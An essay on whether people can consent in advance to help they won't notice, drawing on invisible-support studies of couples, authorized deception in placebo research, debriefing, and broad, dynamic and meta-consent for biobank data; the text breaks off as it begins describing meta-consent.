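# Consenting in advance to help one will not notice

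## Why unnoticed help raises a problem of consent

Unnoticed help is help that the recipient does not perceive, or does not recognize as help, at the time. Much of it happens at home. Suppose Nadia has a professional exam on Saturday. During the week before, her partner Paul swaps a shift so that he can cook, moves the plumber's visit to the following Monday, and asks Nadia's mother to save her family news for the weekend. He mentions none of this to Nadia, who has a quiet week and studies.

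Psychologists have some evidence that help can work better when the recipient doesn't notice it. This raises an ethical problem because people ordinarily make interference in their affairs acceptable by agreeing to it, and Nadia cannot agree to something she does not know about. One proposed answer is advance authorization, in which a person agrees beforehand to a kind of help without being told of each act. Nadia might tell Paul in January, "When I have exams, take things off me, and don't tell me about it." This is general consent, which is consent to a practice or policy. Consent to the instance would mean agreeing to one particular act under that policy, such as rescheduling the plumber.

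Similar agreements already exist for psychological research, the management of politicians' investments and self-adjusting medical devices, and the same question now arises for AI assistants.

### What psychologists found in couples

Psychologists call unnoticed help invisible support. *Visible and Invisible Social Support*, a review article, defines visible support as direct help that recipients recognize as help, and invisible support as help they don't recognize because it comes indirectly. So Nadia may well see Paul cooking but not connect it with her exam.

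People who believe that support is available to them cope better with stress, yet studies of support that people actually received repeatedly failed to find a benefit. To explain this, Bolger, Zuckerman and Kessler (2000) proposed that noticing help has a negative emotional effect, which cancels some of the benefit. They had couples keep daily diaries while one partner prepared for a bar exam, the licensing exam for lawyers. The supporter recorded support given, and the examinee recorded support received. The researchers counted support as invisible when the supporter recorded it but the examinee did not. Many acts of support were invisible in this sense, and they were associated with better adjustment to the stress of the exam.

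Noticing help may harm the person who receives it. Maisel and Gable, in *The Paradox of Received Social Support* (2009), mention several possible reasons: receiving support may lower a person's self-esteem or draw more attention to the problem, and some support is unskilled. If Paul tells Nadia that he has cleared the week, she learns that he thought she needed it cleared, and she thinks more about the exam.

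Diaries don't establish the direction of cause, since Paul might help openly only on days when Nadia is already very distressed. Bolger and Amarel (2007) therefore ran three laboratory experiments with 257 participants in all. Participants were waiting to give a stressful speech, and a peer who was secretly working with the experimenters offered support either openly or in disguise. In one disguised version, quoted by Howland and Simpson in *Getting in Under the Radar*, the peer appeared to ask for their own benefit whether a speaker should summarize at the start and finish on a strong conclusion. Participants in the disguised conditions reported the least distress. Open support either failed to reduce distress or increased it. Howland and Simpson then filmed 85 couples in their laboratory and found that negative emotion dropped most when a partner gave more support and the recipient was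 less aware of it.

Maisel and Gable found that how recipients felt on days of unseen support depended on whether the support was responsive. They followed 67 cohabiting couples for two weeks and asked each person nightly about mood, support given and received, and responsiveness, meaning whether the partner understood, valued and cared for the other person. On days of unseen support, only the giver could rate responsiveness. Compared with days on which neither partner had brought a trouble to the other, the recipient's sadness was almost unchanged when the unseen support was responsive, with a difference of −0.01 on a five-point scale. When it was not responsive, sadness rose by 0.14 and the recipient's sense of connection to the partner fell by 0.23.

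Responsive unseen help therefore left recipients no better off than on an ordinary day. The baseline days were probably days when nothing had gone wrong, so reaching that level on a day with a problem is still worth something. But recipients who noticed responsive support felt more connected than at baseline (by 0.17) and more secure (by 0.09), but also more anxious (by 0.15). Open help that fits the person seems to create closeness that unseen help does not.

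The result about poorly fitted help is the most relevant to consent. Suppose Paul clears Nadia's week the way he would want his own cleared before an exam, and so postpones the study group she relies on. She is worse off, and she cannot tell him to stop because she doesn't know he is doing anything.

Later diary studies have produced mixed evidence for the basic effect. *The effects of daily support transactions during acute stress* (2010) failed to replicate it in the original setting, following 312 law graduates and their partners over the five weeks before the bar exam. On days when partners reported giving emotional support, examinees were in a worse mood that evening, the next morning and the next evening. Emotional support that examinees reported receiving was associated with more vigor. *Does support need to be seen?* (2018) found more favorable results. Across three diary studies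 of 322 married couples, visible support was associated with more relationship satisfaction and more anxiety on the same day. Unseen support had no detectable effect that day but was associated with more satisfaction the next. In the third study, recipients were also happier the next day with their partner's household chores and with the time the couple spent together, so they evidently noticed some of what their partner did.

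No replication of the speech experiments seems to have appeared between 2023 and 2026, and recent work on received support further complicates their findings. *Differential effects of received social support and mental health symptomology on affect*, a 2025 study that sampled people's moods in daily life, found that recently received practical help went with *less* negative mood, even though the recipients had noticed it. The researchers suspect that the result depends on whether the person needed the help and who gave it.

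The evidence supports the modest claim that noticing help sometimes reduces its benefit. That is enough to raise the problem of consent, though the problem would matter less if the effect turned out to be rare.

### The conflict, step by step

The argument runs as follows.

1. To consent to an act, a person must know, at least roughly, what the act is.
2. Some help works only, or works best, if the recipient does not know about the act at the time.
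3. Asking for consent to the act tells the recipient about it.
4. So asking removes some or all of the benefit, and for help of this kind consent to the instance is unavailable.

Paul could ask Nadia on Tuesday whether he may tell her mother not to phone. If Nadia says yes, her consent is valid, but she will spend the evening knowing that her family is being careful around her.

Paul does not have Nadia's consent just because he feels sure she would agree if he asked. His prediction may also be wrong, since partners understand each other less well than they suppose. In Maisel and Gable's diary study, both partners reported that one had supported the other on 683 days, and only one of them reported it on 655 days. Paul could tell Nadia everything on Sunday, when the exam is over. That would respect her wish to know, but it would come too late for her to refuse.

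General consent gets around the argument at the first step, which requires Nadia to know what she is consenting to. If she is consenting to a policy, she can know the policy in January without knowing in June what Paul did on Tuesday, so she still gets the benefit in the second step.

The problem is whether agreeing to a policy means agreeing to every act under it. It often does. Someone who hires a gardener, for example, consents to the pruning without approving each cut. But when Nadia agreed in January, she was probably thinking of meals and plumbers. A request to her mother affects a relationship that isn't Paul's, and it is doubtful that "take things off me" covered it. The more loosely she words the policy, the more acts it covers and the less she knew about any of them when she agreed. And because she doesn't notice the help, she has no particular act to object to if she later has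 second thoughts, whereas someone who hires a gardener can look at the hedge.

### Knowing the type and catching the token

The philosopher Luc Bovens drew a distinction that fits this case closely, though he was writing about public policy. *The Ethics of Nudge* (Bovens, 2008) discusses nudges, which arrange a choice so that a psychological mechanism leads people toward the option that is supposedly better for them or for society. His standard case is a school cafeteria that puts the healthy food first in the line. He notes that such techniques typically work better when people are unaware of them. Students who know why the carrots come first may be less inclined to take them.

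Bovens distinguishes two kinds of transparency. A government has *type interference transparency* if it announces that it will use a certain kind of psychological mechanism, and *token interference transparency* if people can recognize each use. To show that the first is not enough, he imagines a health campaign that splices subliminal pictures of happy carrot-eaters into a television program. The government could announce the campaign, but no viewer could detect any of the images. He argues that citizens who approved it would be authorizing images they could not monitor, and could only hope that the next ones were not advertisements for the incumbent.

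Full token transparency would require a billboard beside the food explaining the arrangement, which would reduce its effect. Bovens therefore settles for a weaker condition, that a watchful person must be able in principle to identify and unmask each use, even if most people never look. The cafeteria meets this condition, unlike the subliminal images.

Nadia's January agreement gives her type transparency. Paul's acts also meet the weaker token condition. The plumber has a record of the changed appointment and her mother would tell her if she asked, so if Nadia grew suspicious, she could reconstruct the whole week. If she had agreed to receive help that left no trace, she would lack this safeguard, however clearly she had worded the agreement.

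Bovens devised the condition to protect people who never wanted their government to nudge them. He worries less about influence that people choose for themselves. Someone who picks a partner partly for their nudging, or who takes a job at an openly paternalistic company, has little reason to object when the fridge or the lunch line is arranged to favor healthy options. In his view, a nudge is more troubling the less control people have over being nudged. Nadia chose Paul and can call the arrangement off, so her case is among the easiest to justify.

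Discoverability lets Nadia check whether Paul is keeping to what she agreed, though she may not need it to resist what he has arranged. De Marco and Douglas argue in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* that a nudge can be easy to resist without being transparent, and they may well be right. If Nadia wants to hear the family news on Wednesday, she can phone her mother, whatever Paul has arranged. But being free to phone her mother does not give Nadia a way to check that Paul is keeping to the agreement.

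Bovens also observes that even people who nudge themselves, for instance by rearranging their own fridge, benefit most when their knowledge of having done so is latent, or when they manage to forget it. By the same reasoning, Nadia's agreement might work best once it has faded from her mind. But she will not think to revise an agreement she has forgotten, so a long-standing authorization may become less trustworthy as it becomes more effective.

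### Saying nothing, and causing a false belief

So far Paul has only withheld information. Nadia does not know that he moved the plumber, but he has not led her to believe anything false. Philosophers usually treat deception as more serious than withholding information, and general consent to silence does not obviously include consent to deception.

Someone who helps unnoticed can easily go from staying silent to misleading. On Thursday Nadia remarks that the week has been strangely calm, and Paul says nothing. When she asks whether her mother is all right, since she hasn't called, Paul misleads her by saying that her mother must be busy. After the exam Nadia tells a friend, "I managed this alone," and because she believes it, she signs up for two exams at once in the autumn. Paul never told her that she had managed alone, but he arranged a week that made it the natural conclusion and didn't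 correct her while she planned around it.

The slide is hard to avoid because unnoticed help may work partly through the recipient's false belief that she managed alone. Bolger and Amarel explained their results by proposing that open support signals to recipients that they look unable to cope, while disguised support does not. A person can be spared that signal without believing anything false, but someone who does well after help she did not recognize will often credit herself. We can't tell from the speech experiments whether silence alone would be enough, because the peer in them disguised advice by pretending to ask a question. Some of the best evidence for unnoticed help therefore comes from help given through mild deception.

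If Nadia remembers that she agreed in general to Paul's help, she knows that a calm week before an exam may be partly his doing, and she can no longer assume that she managed alone. This makes the help more honest, although it may make it less beneficial.

Nadia could also authorize the misleading answers. Some researchers ask participants for similar permission, warning them before enrollment that the study will mislead them in ways they will not hear about until later. In a marriage, a spouse would need to state this permission separately, because "Don't tell me" does not plainly include "lie to me if I ask." If it did, Nadia would also lose her easiest way of checking on Paul, and his acts would be more like the subliminal pictures.

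### A known promise with unseen acts

The puzzle that started the research gives a reason to hope that general consent might preserve the benefit. Psychologists distinguish perceived support, a person's judgment that family and friends would help if needed, from received support, the help that actually arrives. Haber, Cohen and colleagues (2007) note in *The relationship between self-reported received and perceived social support* that only perceived support is consistently linked to health.

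Newer and much larger reviews reach similar conclusions. *Social support and psychological adjustment* pools 60 meta-analyses, covering more than 2,700 studies and 2.1 million participants. The overall correlation between support and adjustment was 0.24, modest but robust, and stronger for perceived than for received support. *How does perceived social support relate to human thriving?* (Yeo, Lansford and Rudolph, 2025) reviews 604 studies of perceived support alone and finds links to health, education, work and risk-taking. According to *How Social Support Fuels Human Thriving*, a notice of the review from Duke University's DUPRI, these links held over time as well as at a single moment.

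Together with the diary studies, this suggests a way to arrange the help. People who believe help is available tend to do well, but noticing it arrive can hurt. If Paul promised in January to help and said nothing when he did so in June, Nadia could believe help was available without being hurt by noticing it. The agreement would then make the help permissible and also give her the comfort of knowing that somebody has her back, which she would miss if Paul helped in secret without ever having asked.

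This argument is tentative because the reviews report correlations, and people who are already doing well may be more inclined to think that others would help them. A promise might also fail to produce that belief. The National Cancer Institute's *Social Support* describes perceived support as only weakly related to support actually given, and it is unclear what would sustain the belief if all the help went unnoticed. For example, Nadia might look back over three quiet exam weeks and wonder whether Paul had forgotten.

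Or Nadia might suspect Paul's help everywhere. Once she knows that he may have arranged any calm evening, each one can make her think he believes she isn't coping. She would then have the drawback of visible help with nothing definite to thank him for. Petrova (2025), in *Study finds gratitude mediates the impact of support in long-term relationships*, reports research in which couples' satisfaction from helping each other depended heavily on the gratitude the help inspired. Nadia can be grateful for the promise, though it is an open question whether this makes up for the meals and phone calls she never hears about.

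No published study appears to have tested invisible support after a general agreement to it. The recipients in the diary studies and speech experiments had agreed to take part in research, which is very different from agreeing that someone close to them should help them unseen. Researchers could test such an agreement by recruiting couples before an exam, having a random half make an agreement like Nadia's, and asking the supporters in both groups to help quietly. They could then compare the examinees' moods and how much of the result they credit to themselves. The nearest work is on video games whose difficulty drops unannounced when a player struggles, though there the help comes from a program and only a score is at stake.

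## Research participants told in advance that they will be deceived

Researchers who study the placebo effect have a difficulty much like Paul's. The placebo effect is the improvement people can get from a treatment with no active ingredient, largely because they expect it to help. To measure it, researchers often tell people something false about what they are taking, and nobody can knowingly agree to believe a particular falsehood. Some ethicists therefore propose authorized deception, in which researchers tell people before they enroll that the study will involve deception, but not what the deception is. Participants consent to being misled in general, and researchers reveal the particular falsehood only after the study is over.

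Psychologists have been testing versions of this agreement since the 1970s.

### Agreeing to be misled

Some placebo studies cannot avoid lying. In a balanced placebo design, researchers vary what participants receive and, independently, what they believe they are receiving. This makes four groups, two of which hear something false:

| | Gets the drug | Gets a placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Hears "this is the drug" | True | False |
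| Hears "this is a placebo" | False | True |

Comparing the groups separates the drug's chemical effect from the effect of expecting it. An ordinary double-blind trial involves no lie, because participants know they will get either the drug or a placebo, and neither they nor the researchers know which. In *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005) wrote that they knew of no trial that had used the balanced design with patients, although researchers had used it with healthy volunteers to study alcohol, caffeine and nicotine.

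Psychologists who deceive research participants usually explain the deception only afterwards. The American Psychological Association's code allows this if the study is valuable enough, no honest method would work, and the researchers don't expect the deception to cause physical pain or severe distress. The researchers must later explain the deception and let participants withdraw their data. Miller and colleagues object that someone who would refuse to join any deceptive study never gets the chance to refuse. In one of their examples, researchers gave asthma patients inhaled salt water and described it either as a drug that opens the airways or as one that narrows them. The patients had been told that the study was about how asthma medicines produce their benefits and whether describing a medicine's possible effects changes the response to it, but not that they would get a placebo. The published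 report stated that all the patients had given informed consent.

The bioethicist David Wendler had already suggested a remedy. Wendler (1996) proposed "second order consent", a requirement that researchers inform people of the use of deception before they enroll. Wendler and Franklin Miller took the idea up again in 2004, in *Deception in the Pursuit of Science*, and limited what the deception could be about. Researchers should not deceive people about anything that would affect their willingness to take part, including the risks and possible benefits. The 2005 article applied the proposal to placebo research and supplied a paragraph for the consent form. Anyone who reads it learns that

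- the investigators have "intentionally misdescribed certain aspects of the study";
- they need to do this to get valid results;
- an independent ethics committee has determined that the form describes the major risks and benefits accurately;
- an investigator will explain the misdescribed parts at the end.

Miller and colleagues want three safeguards together. An independent committee must review the study beforehand and find that the deception is necessary and that the study is valuable enough to justify its risks, including the deception itself. The consent form must disclose that the study uses deception. When participants finish their part, researchers must debrief them by explaining what was hidden and why.

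The committee gives a participant grounds to trust the agreement. She can't weigh a risk she doesn't know about, but the committee has seen the whole design and has no stake in the results. Nadia has no such independent reviewer. Her mother knows about the phone calls and the plumber knows about the appointment, but only Paul, who made the plan, knows all of it.

The warning also has to be true, and researchers tend to soften it. In one study of the stimulant dexamfetamine that used the balanced design, researchers told volunteers that some information "may be inaccurate". Miller and colleagues call this an understatement, since the design guaranteed that the researchers would lie to some of them. In a later brain-imaging study, *Isolating Brain Mechanisms of Expectancy Effects on Pain*, researchers told participants that they might receive misleading information at some point, but told every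 one of them that an inert substance was a painkiller.

### Whether a warning spoils the effect

One objection to authorized deception is that people who expect a trick will look for it and behave differently. If so, it would fail for the same reason as asking Nadia on Tuesday about the phone call.

Miller and colleagues describe two early experiments that found no such problem. Holmes and Bennett (1974) told psychology students that they would receive two to eight painful electric shocks after a red light came on, but gave them none. Students who had learned beforehand that psychologists occasionally use deception were just as anxious as the others, as measured by their own reports, pulse and breathing. But they had not been told that this particular experiment involved deception, which would have been a very different warning.

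Wiener and Erker (1986) came closer. They gave 68 psychology undergraduates transcripts from a real rape trial and told them the jury's verdict, truthfully in some cases and falsely in others. Half of the students had signed a form warning that "you may be purposefully misinformed". The warning did not detectably change how they assigned responsibility for the rape. But psychology students often know that psychologists deceive people, so the unwarned students in both experiments may have partly expected deception, which would hide any effect of the warning.

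The most direct test is Martin and Katz's *Inclusion of authorized deception in the informed consent process* (2010). They recruited 40 healthy adults, mostly students, with flyers on a university campus and randomly assigned 20 to each of two consent forms. The forms were identical except that one ended with the paragraph Miller and colleagues recommended, which the experimenter also read aloud.

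Everyone then heard that the study was testing a new anesthetic cream called Alevocaine. The experimenter wore a white coat, and the laboratory looked like a doctor's office. Alevocaine and the "control cream" were both ordinary moisturizers.

1. The researchers applied heat to each person's forearm and worked out which temperatures that person would rate as 3 and as 6 on a pain scale from 0 to 10.
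2. They put the two creams on neighboring patches of skin. In a series of trials they secretly used the milder temperature on the Alevocaine patch and the hotter one on the control patch, so that Alevocaine seemed to work.
3. In the final trial they used the hotter temperature on both. The placebo effect was the pain rating for the control cream minus the rating for Alevocaine.

The placebo effect averaged 1.05 points in the warned group and 1.40 in the unwarned group, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.57). Martin and Katz concluded that the warning does not affect the size of the placebo effect.

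That conclusion is too strong for a study of 40 people. The standard deviations were 1.43 in the warned group and 2.35 in the unwarned group, so the standard error of the difference is √(1.43²/20 + 2.35²/20), or about 0.62. The difference was −0.35 points, with a 95% interval from about −1.6 to +0.9, and the effect in the unwarned group was 1.40 points. The warning could therefore have removed most of the placebo effect or made it considerably larger.

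The results show that the effect can survive a warning. Taken alone, the warned group's average of 1.05 has an interval from about 0.4 to 1.7, which excludes zero. How much the warning reduces the effect is still unknown. With scores this variable, a study would need around 120 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the loss of half the effect.

Most warned participants (85%) wondered which parts of the study the researchers had misdescribed, but only nine of the 20 wondered at some stage whether Alevocaine was a real drug, compared with seven of the 20 unwarned participants. Nearly all the warned participants said the warning had made them curious, and 30% said it had made them anxious. The two groups did not differ in mood after the debriefing.

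Nobody declined to take part after reading the warning, and nobody in either group withdrew their data. This is weak evidence about how the warning affects enrollment, because these people had already answered a flyer and come to the laboratory to earn $20. Even if one person in ten would refuse, a sample of 20 would contain no refusals about 12% of the time.

Martin and Katz also asked participants afterward how they felt about the warning. Of the 20 who were warned, 19 were content to have been told. Thirteen of them clearly preferred it, and seven of those said they would otherwise have felt something like anger, disappointment or being cheated. Yet 17 of the 20 unwarned participants did not wish they had been told, and none of them reported the anger that some warned participants had predicted. Ten of the 17 thought a warning would have made them suspicious and biased their answers.

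Martin and Katz consider one explanation, that people who had just been fooled played down their annoyance in front of the person who had fooled them. People may also tend to approve of whichever procedure they went through. In either case, their contentment afterwards is weak evidence of what they would have authorized beforehand. If Paul tells Nadia on Sunday what he did, and she says she is glad he didn't ask, her answer doesn't show that she would have agreed in advance. People could instead settle beforehand how they want to be asked, a choice that ethicists of health research call meta-consent.

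No larger comparison of warned and unwarned participants seems to have appeared by 2026, but researchers have begun to use the warning with patients. In *Placebo response mitigation with a participant-focused psychoeducational procedure*, people with major depressive or psychotic disorders joined what they believed was a two-week trial of an antidepressant, with a 50% chance of getting the drug. All got a placebo. The consent form disclosed that the study involved some deception, and the researchers debriefed everyone at the end. The study does not show how the warning affected the results, because everyone received it.

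University ethics boards already support authorized deception, even without a better test of it. Northwestern University's *Guidance for Research Involving Deception or Incomplete Disclosure* recommends it "whenever possible". That seems reasonable, given that the alternative is to deceive people who never had a chance to object. Miller and colleagues point out that if a warning did drive people away, it would show that they did not want to be deceived, which would be a reason to doubt the studies that gave no warning.

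### What patients make of it

Patients have more to lose than students do, and they normally expect the people treating them to tell the truth. Boter, van Delden and colleagues (2004), in *Patients' evaluation of informed consent to postponed information*, tried a milder kind of advance agreement with stroke patients in the Netherlands. They were testing whether an outreach program helped patients after discharge from hospital. Patients in such a program inevitably notice it, and those who knew they were in the comparison group might have rated their recovery differently.

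The researchers therefore told patients that the study was about patients' needs six months after discharge. They added that they had another research question, which carried no risk, and that they could not reveal it yet but would explain it later. They waited until patients had agreed before randomly assigning them to the program or to standard care. Six months later, everyone received a letter with the missing information.

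Five of the 123 eligible patients declined, four because of their age and one because she had found earlier questionnaires a burden. The researchers later reached 102 patients, 79 of whom had read the letter. None of the 79 trusted doctors less as a result. One was less willing to join future studies, two had negative feelings about the letter, and six had not understood it. The most common reactions were that the information was unimportant and that the reason for withholding it was understandable.

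This is encouraging for Nadia and Paul, because the researchers withheld something without saying anything false, and Paul's help began the same way. But the secret carried no risk and concerned the design of a study, so it was easy to forgive. One of the two unhappy patients thought it strange that she had not received the information at the start. She had agreed to this six months earlier and may have forgotten. If so, her agreement was still on file but was no longer of any use to her.

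People were much less comfortable with a study that would involve lying about treatment for depression. For *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception* (2007), Dowrick, Hughes and colleagues interviewed 14 general practitioners, eight psychiatrists and five patients in Liverpool about a hypothetical balanced placebo trial. The overwhelming majority rejected a version in which participants would learn of the deception only afterwards. Interviewees most often accepted authorized deception, but they reached no consensus on any version.

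Several thought it would also be pointless, because participants would guess the lie. A patient who knows that an antidepressant trial contains a deception has few possibilities to consider. One doctor said that "you might as well just do a placebo controlled trial". Dowrick and colleagues eventually agreed that the safeguards would probably defeat the purpose of the design, and concluded that such trials may not be feasible.

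The interviews also revealed conditions that an ethics committee might miss. Interviewees wanted a short trial and a thorough explanation afterwards. One doctor could imagine deceiving patients for a couple of weeks but not for two months, which is awkward because antidepressants take weeks to work. Doctors tended to prefer not to know about the deception, so that they could be honest with their patients, while patients tended to want their doctor to know so that the doctor could protect them. The interviews included five patients, selected by their own doctors, so these are only hints. But the patients' preference makes sense, because I would want somebody on my side to know about anything that had to be hidden from me.

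Dowrick and colleagues also discuss an arrangement closer to Nadia's, in which people who had been treated for depression could agree while well to join a deceptive trial if they became depressed again. The researchers doubt that this agreement would still be valid by then, because people change their minds and consent is a continuing process. Nadia's January agreement has the same weakness in June, especially if she has half forgotten it.

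### How much the warning should contain

The philosopher Sungwoo Um thinks the recommended paragraph leaves people knowing too little. In *Honesty in Human Subject Research* (2024), Um argues that people have a right not to be deceived, based on their interest in being in touch with reality. This right is separate from the right to make one's own choices. Someone who lies to you about your bank balance violates your right not to be deceived even if you never meant to spend the money. So the fact that participants would have joined a study had they known the truth isn't enough to justify deceiving them. They have to waive the right, and Um doubts that a "global" agreement to be deceived about certain unnamed aspects of a study is enough to do so.

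Wendler and Miller had responded to this kind of worry by pointing out that participants never know everything about a study. But as Um answers, this doesn't show that researchers can't tell them more than they do, and Um suggests two ways to do so.

One method is to list the possibilities in advance. The researcher tells participants that the pill may be either the drug or a sugar pill, and asks whether they would take it on those terms. They can refuse if either possibility is unacceptable. Participants who agree don't know which pill they took, but nobody has lied to them, as the researcher would have by telling everyone they were getting the drug when half were not.

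Telling participants in advance that they may get a placebo is honest, and double-blind trials already do it, but it changes the thing under study. Someone who thinks she has a 50% chance of getting a painkiller expects less relief than someone who is sure of it. Dowrick and colleagues mention a pain study with this limitation. The researchers told participants that they would start on a placebo, that a drug might replace it later, and that they might not be told about the switch. This reproduced three of the four groups in the balanced design without any lying. The missing group was people who believe they have the drug but don't, and that group shows the placebo effect most directly.

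Um also suggests naming the domain in which deception may occur. Poker players agree to bluffing about their cards, so a bluff is not dishonest, but hiding an extra card up a sleeve is cheating because nobody agreed to that. A researcher could likewise tell participants that they may be deceived only about how effective the pills are.

Naming the domain of a deception can reveal the deception if the domain is narrow. If Martin and Katz had warned people that they might be deceived about the cream's effectiveness, many more of them would presumably have guessed that it was fake. Naming the domain works better when many things in it could be false. In Um's example, participants in perception research know that some of the sights and sounds may be misleading but can't tell which.

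Help in a household is more like the perception study than like the cream. Suppose Nadia had said in January, "You can rearrange chores and appointments, and you can ask people to hold back ordinary news. Don't keep anything from me about anyone's health, or about money." Paul would have known that he could ask her mother to hold back family gossip, but that he could not cover up an illness. Yet on Tuesday evening Nadia would hardly know more about what he had done that day, because her permission covers dozens of possible acts and on most days he does none of them. Um's repairs may therefore suit unnoticed help better than the placebo research he proposed them for.

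Um accepts that the repairs don't work in every case. In covert research, for instance, people don't know they are taking part, so the researcher can't name a domain to them.

### What debriefing can repair

The University of Arizona's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* (2024) requires debriefing in deceptive studies and treats it as an essential part of informed consent. Debriefing is meant to correct the false belief, relieve any distress, make researchers justify themselves to the people they deceived, and let those people withdraw their data.

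Debriefing cannot replace consent. Miller and colleagues compare it to paying compensation for an injury, which may be the right thing to do but doesn't rule out that someone violated your rights. Um adds that a participant who learns the truth afterwards can forgive the researcher or put up with what happened, but can no longer decline to take part. Even if she withdraws her data, she has still taken part.

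Debriefing does not always undo the harm of deception. Some psychologists study ostracism by making participants feel excluded, and *When a Negative Experience Sticks With You* warns that researchers may be wrong to trust debriefing to restore participants' well-being. It recommends telling participants beforehand that unpleasant experiences may occur, without specifying what they are, which is close to authorized deception. Radford University's *Deception in Research* says that debriefing may be inappropriate if it would cause more harm than the deception did.

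Learning the truth can also take away the benefit, a problem that matters more when the deception is meant to help. *Reactions to treatment debriefing among the participants of a placebo controlled trial* (Di Blasi, Crawford and colleagues, 2005) cites a trial in which patients had improved on a placebo. When the researchers told them what they had been taking, most relapsed and needed the real medicine.

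Di Blasi and colleagues surveyed 42 people who had taken part in a trial of injections for heel pain and had never learned which injection they got. Thirty-five of them (83%) wanted to know, including six of the seven who had improved on the placebo. When this last group found out, their reactions ranged from embarrassment to delight at what their own bodies had done. But the trial had ended more than a year before, and immediate reactions can't show whether anyone's pain came back. Still, the survey shows that people who have benefited from not knowing something may want to know it.

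In some cases the secret was unnecessary. ACRP's *Open-Label (Honest) Placebos May Work as Well as Double-Blind Placebos* (2021) reports a trial with 262 adults who had irritable bowel syndrome. Those who knowingly took a placebo improved as much as those who took one without knowing, and more than those who got no pill. The timing of the truth may matter, because the patients who relapsed had been relying on a drug and then learned they weren't getting it, whereas those who knowingly took a placebo in this trial never believed it was a drug. This is a reason to check whether help works just as well in the open before hiding it for the recipient's own good.

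### From a laboratory to someone who looks after you

Miller and colleagues think that authorized deception can be acceptable in research partly because a researcher is not there to look after the participant. Research serves future patients, and its methods, such as assigning treatments at random, differ from those of medical care. Deception that would be fraudulent in a clinic is therefore not necessarily wrong in a study.

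Miller and colleagues make an exception for researchers who also treat the participants. In one experiment, 13 women with irritable bowel syndrome underwent painful stretching of the rectum with a balloon. They were told that the study was testing four drugs, but it used one painkiller in two forms and two placebos. The gastroenterologist who carried it out was their regular doctor. A patient who learns that her doctor deceived her in a study has reason to wonder about what the doctor tells her at the next appointment. Miller and colleagues consider it difficult, if not impossible, to avoid violating medical ethics in such a case, even with every safeguard in place. They propose having a different doctor run the experiment.

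Paul can't hand the job to a stranger. His help depends on knowing Nadia well, and she relies on him for the truth about most of her daily life. In this respect he resembles the gastroenterologist much more than he resembles Martin and Katz.

In *Placebo Effects and Informed Consent*, the philosopher Alfano would nevertheless allow authorized deception in treatment, for the patient's benefit. He starts from side effects that become more likely when a doctor mentions them. Among men taking finasteride, a drug for hair loss, 9.6% of those not warned about erectile dysfunction reported it, compared with 30.9% of those who were warned. Alfano suggests that the doctor could explain this pattern in general terms and ask permission not to name the side effects until the treatment is over. The doctor could also ask permission to give the patient a false belief where this would reduce symptoms.

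This closely resembles unnoticed help and has similar dangers. A patient who expects unnamed side effects may worry about everything, or may dismiss the signs of a stroke as one of the effects the doctor left out. Alfano proposes two safeguards. The doctor can give the patient a sealed envelope containing the truth, to open if something unexpected happens. The patient can also choose a confidant who knows the truth, watches him and speaks up if necessary. Blease (2015) replied in *Authorized Concealment and Authorized Deception* that such well-intended secrets are likely to cause nocebo effects, the harms that come from expecting harm. Nobody seems to have tested who is right.

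Both safeguards would work for Nadia. Paul could keep a dated note of what he did in a drawer she is free to open, and a friend of hers could know the plan. Either would give her the kind of protection research participants get from the ethics committee, though it would also tempt her to find out what he did.

Research also differs from help in whom the deception is meant to benefit. People usually justify everyday deception by the good of the person deceived, but Miller and colleagues note that researchers can't do this, since they deceive participants for the benefit of science. Paul has a better excuse because he can say he is deceiving Nadia for her own good. But this also makes him the judge of what is good for her, and the diary studies of couples found that unseen help leaves people sadder when it doesn't fit them.

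The bigger difference is that a study ends. Martin and Katz misled their participants for a single laboratory session, and the 20 who read the warning knew when they agreed that an explanation would follow. Nadia's agreement has no end date by which Paul must tell her everything. Telling people later is an obvious safeguard for any unseen help, whether it comes from a husband or an AI system, but when the help continues, each disclosure also teaches them what to look for. If Paul explains after the June exam that he moved the plumber and spoke to her mother, Nadia keeps the benefit she had in June, but she will know why when the phone goes quiet again in November.

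## Choosing in advance how to be asked: consent for health data

Medical researchers need the kind of permission Paul got from Nadia, but from hundreds of thousands of people. A biobank stores blood, tissue and other samples, usually linked to health records, for researchers to use over decades. UK Biobank, for example, set out to recruit 500,000 people aged 40 to 69. When a woman gives blood at 45, nobody can tell her which studies will use it when she is 60, because nobody has thought of them yet. Sheehan, Thompson and colleagues (2019), in *Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research*, note that few people foresaw biobanks sequencing the whole genome of every sample, or drug companies investing in biobanks set up with public money. The same problem arises with health registers, which hold data that doctors collected for treatment.

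Researchers could contact her before each study, but this is expensive and some people never answer. Repeated requests may also make her answers worthless. In *Informed consent and routinisation*, the ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm distinguish consent fatigue, in which people who are asked too often stop agreeing, from routinisation, in which they keep agreeing or refusing out of habit.

Ploug and Holm looked for routinisation in a survey of 1,372 Danish internet users. Sixty percent did not read the conditions of use for at least two of six common kinds of online service, such as banking and shopping, and 10% did not read them for any of the six. Many said that they had to read such conditions too often, or that the conditions were all the same. Most respondents came through Facebook and their average age was 29, so the percentages may not hold for other people. But agreeing out of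 habit gives little protection to anyone. If Paul asked Nadia before every errand, she would probably soon be agreeing without listening.

### What each kind of consent lets a person control

Ethicists have proposed several alternatives, which differ in how often researchers ask and about what.

| Type | When researchers ask | What the person controls |
|---|---|---|
| Specific consent | Before every study | Whether each study may use her data |
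| Broad consent | Once, then again only for a study outside the agreed limits | The kinds of research, and the rules it must follow |
| Blanket consent | Once | Whether to take part at all |
| Dynamic consent | Through an online account, whenever a new use comes up | Each new use, and often how much she hears about it |

Dynamic consent overlaps with other models of consent. Wiertz and Boldt (2022), in *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments*, describe it as a platform for requesting consent rather than a type of consent, since a person could use it to give either specific or broad consent.

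Broad consent also usually comes with supervision. *Context-Relative Norms Determine the Appropriate Type of Consent in Clinical Biobanks* distinguishes it from blanket consent on this basis, since under broad consent an ethics committee checks that each new use stays within the biobank's purpose. People who give blanket consent can still withdraw, but Thompson and McNamee (2017) point out in *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* that this option helps them only if they know what research is going on, and that data is very hard to remove once a biobank has anonymized and linked it.

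Nadia's "take things off me, and don't tell me about it" is broad consent, since it covers only the exam weeks. But it sets so few limits within them that Paul could easily treat it as blanket consent.

### A choice about future choices

Ploug and Holm proposed that people should decide for themselves which of these they want, and for what. They call this meta-consent. As Ploug and Holm (2015), in *Meta consent*, describe it, the system would work like this:

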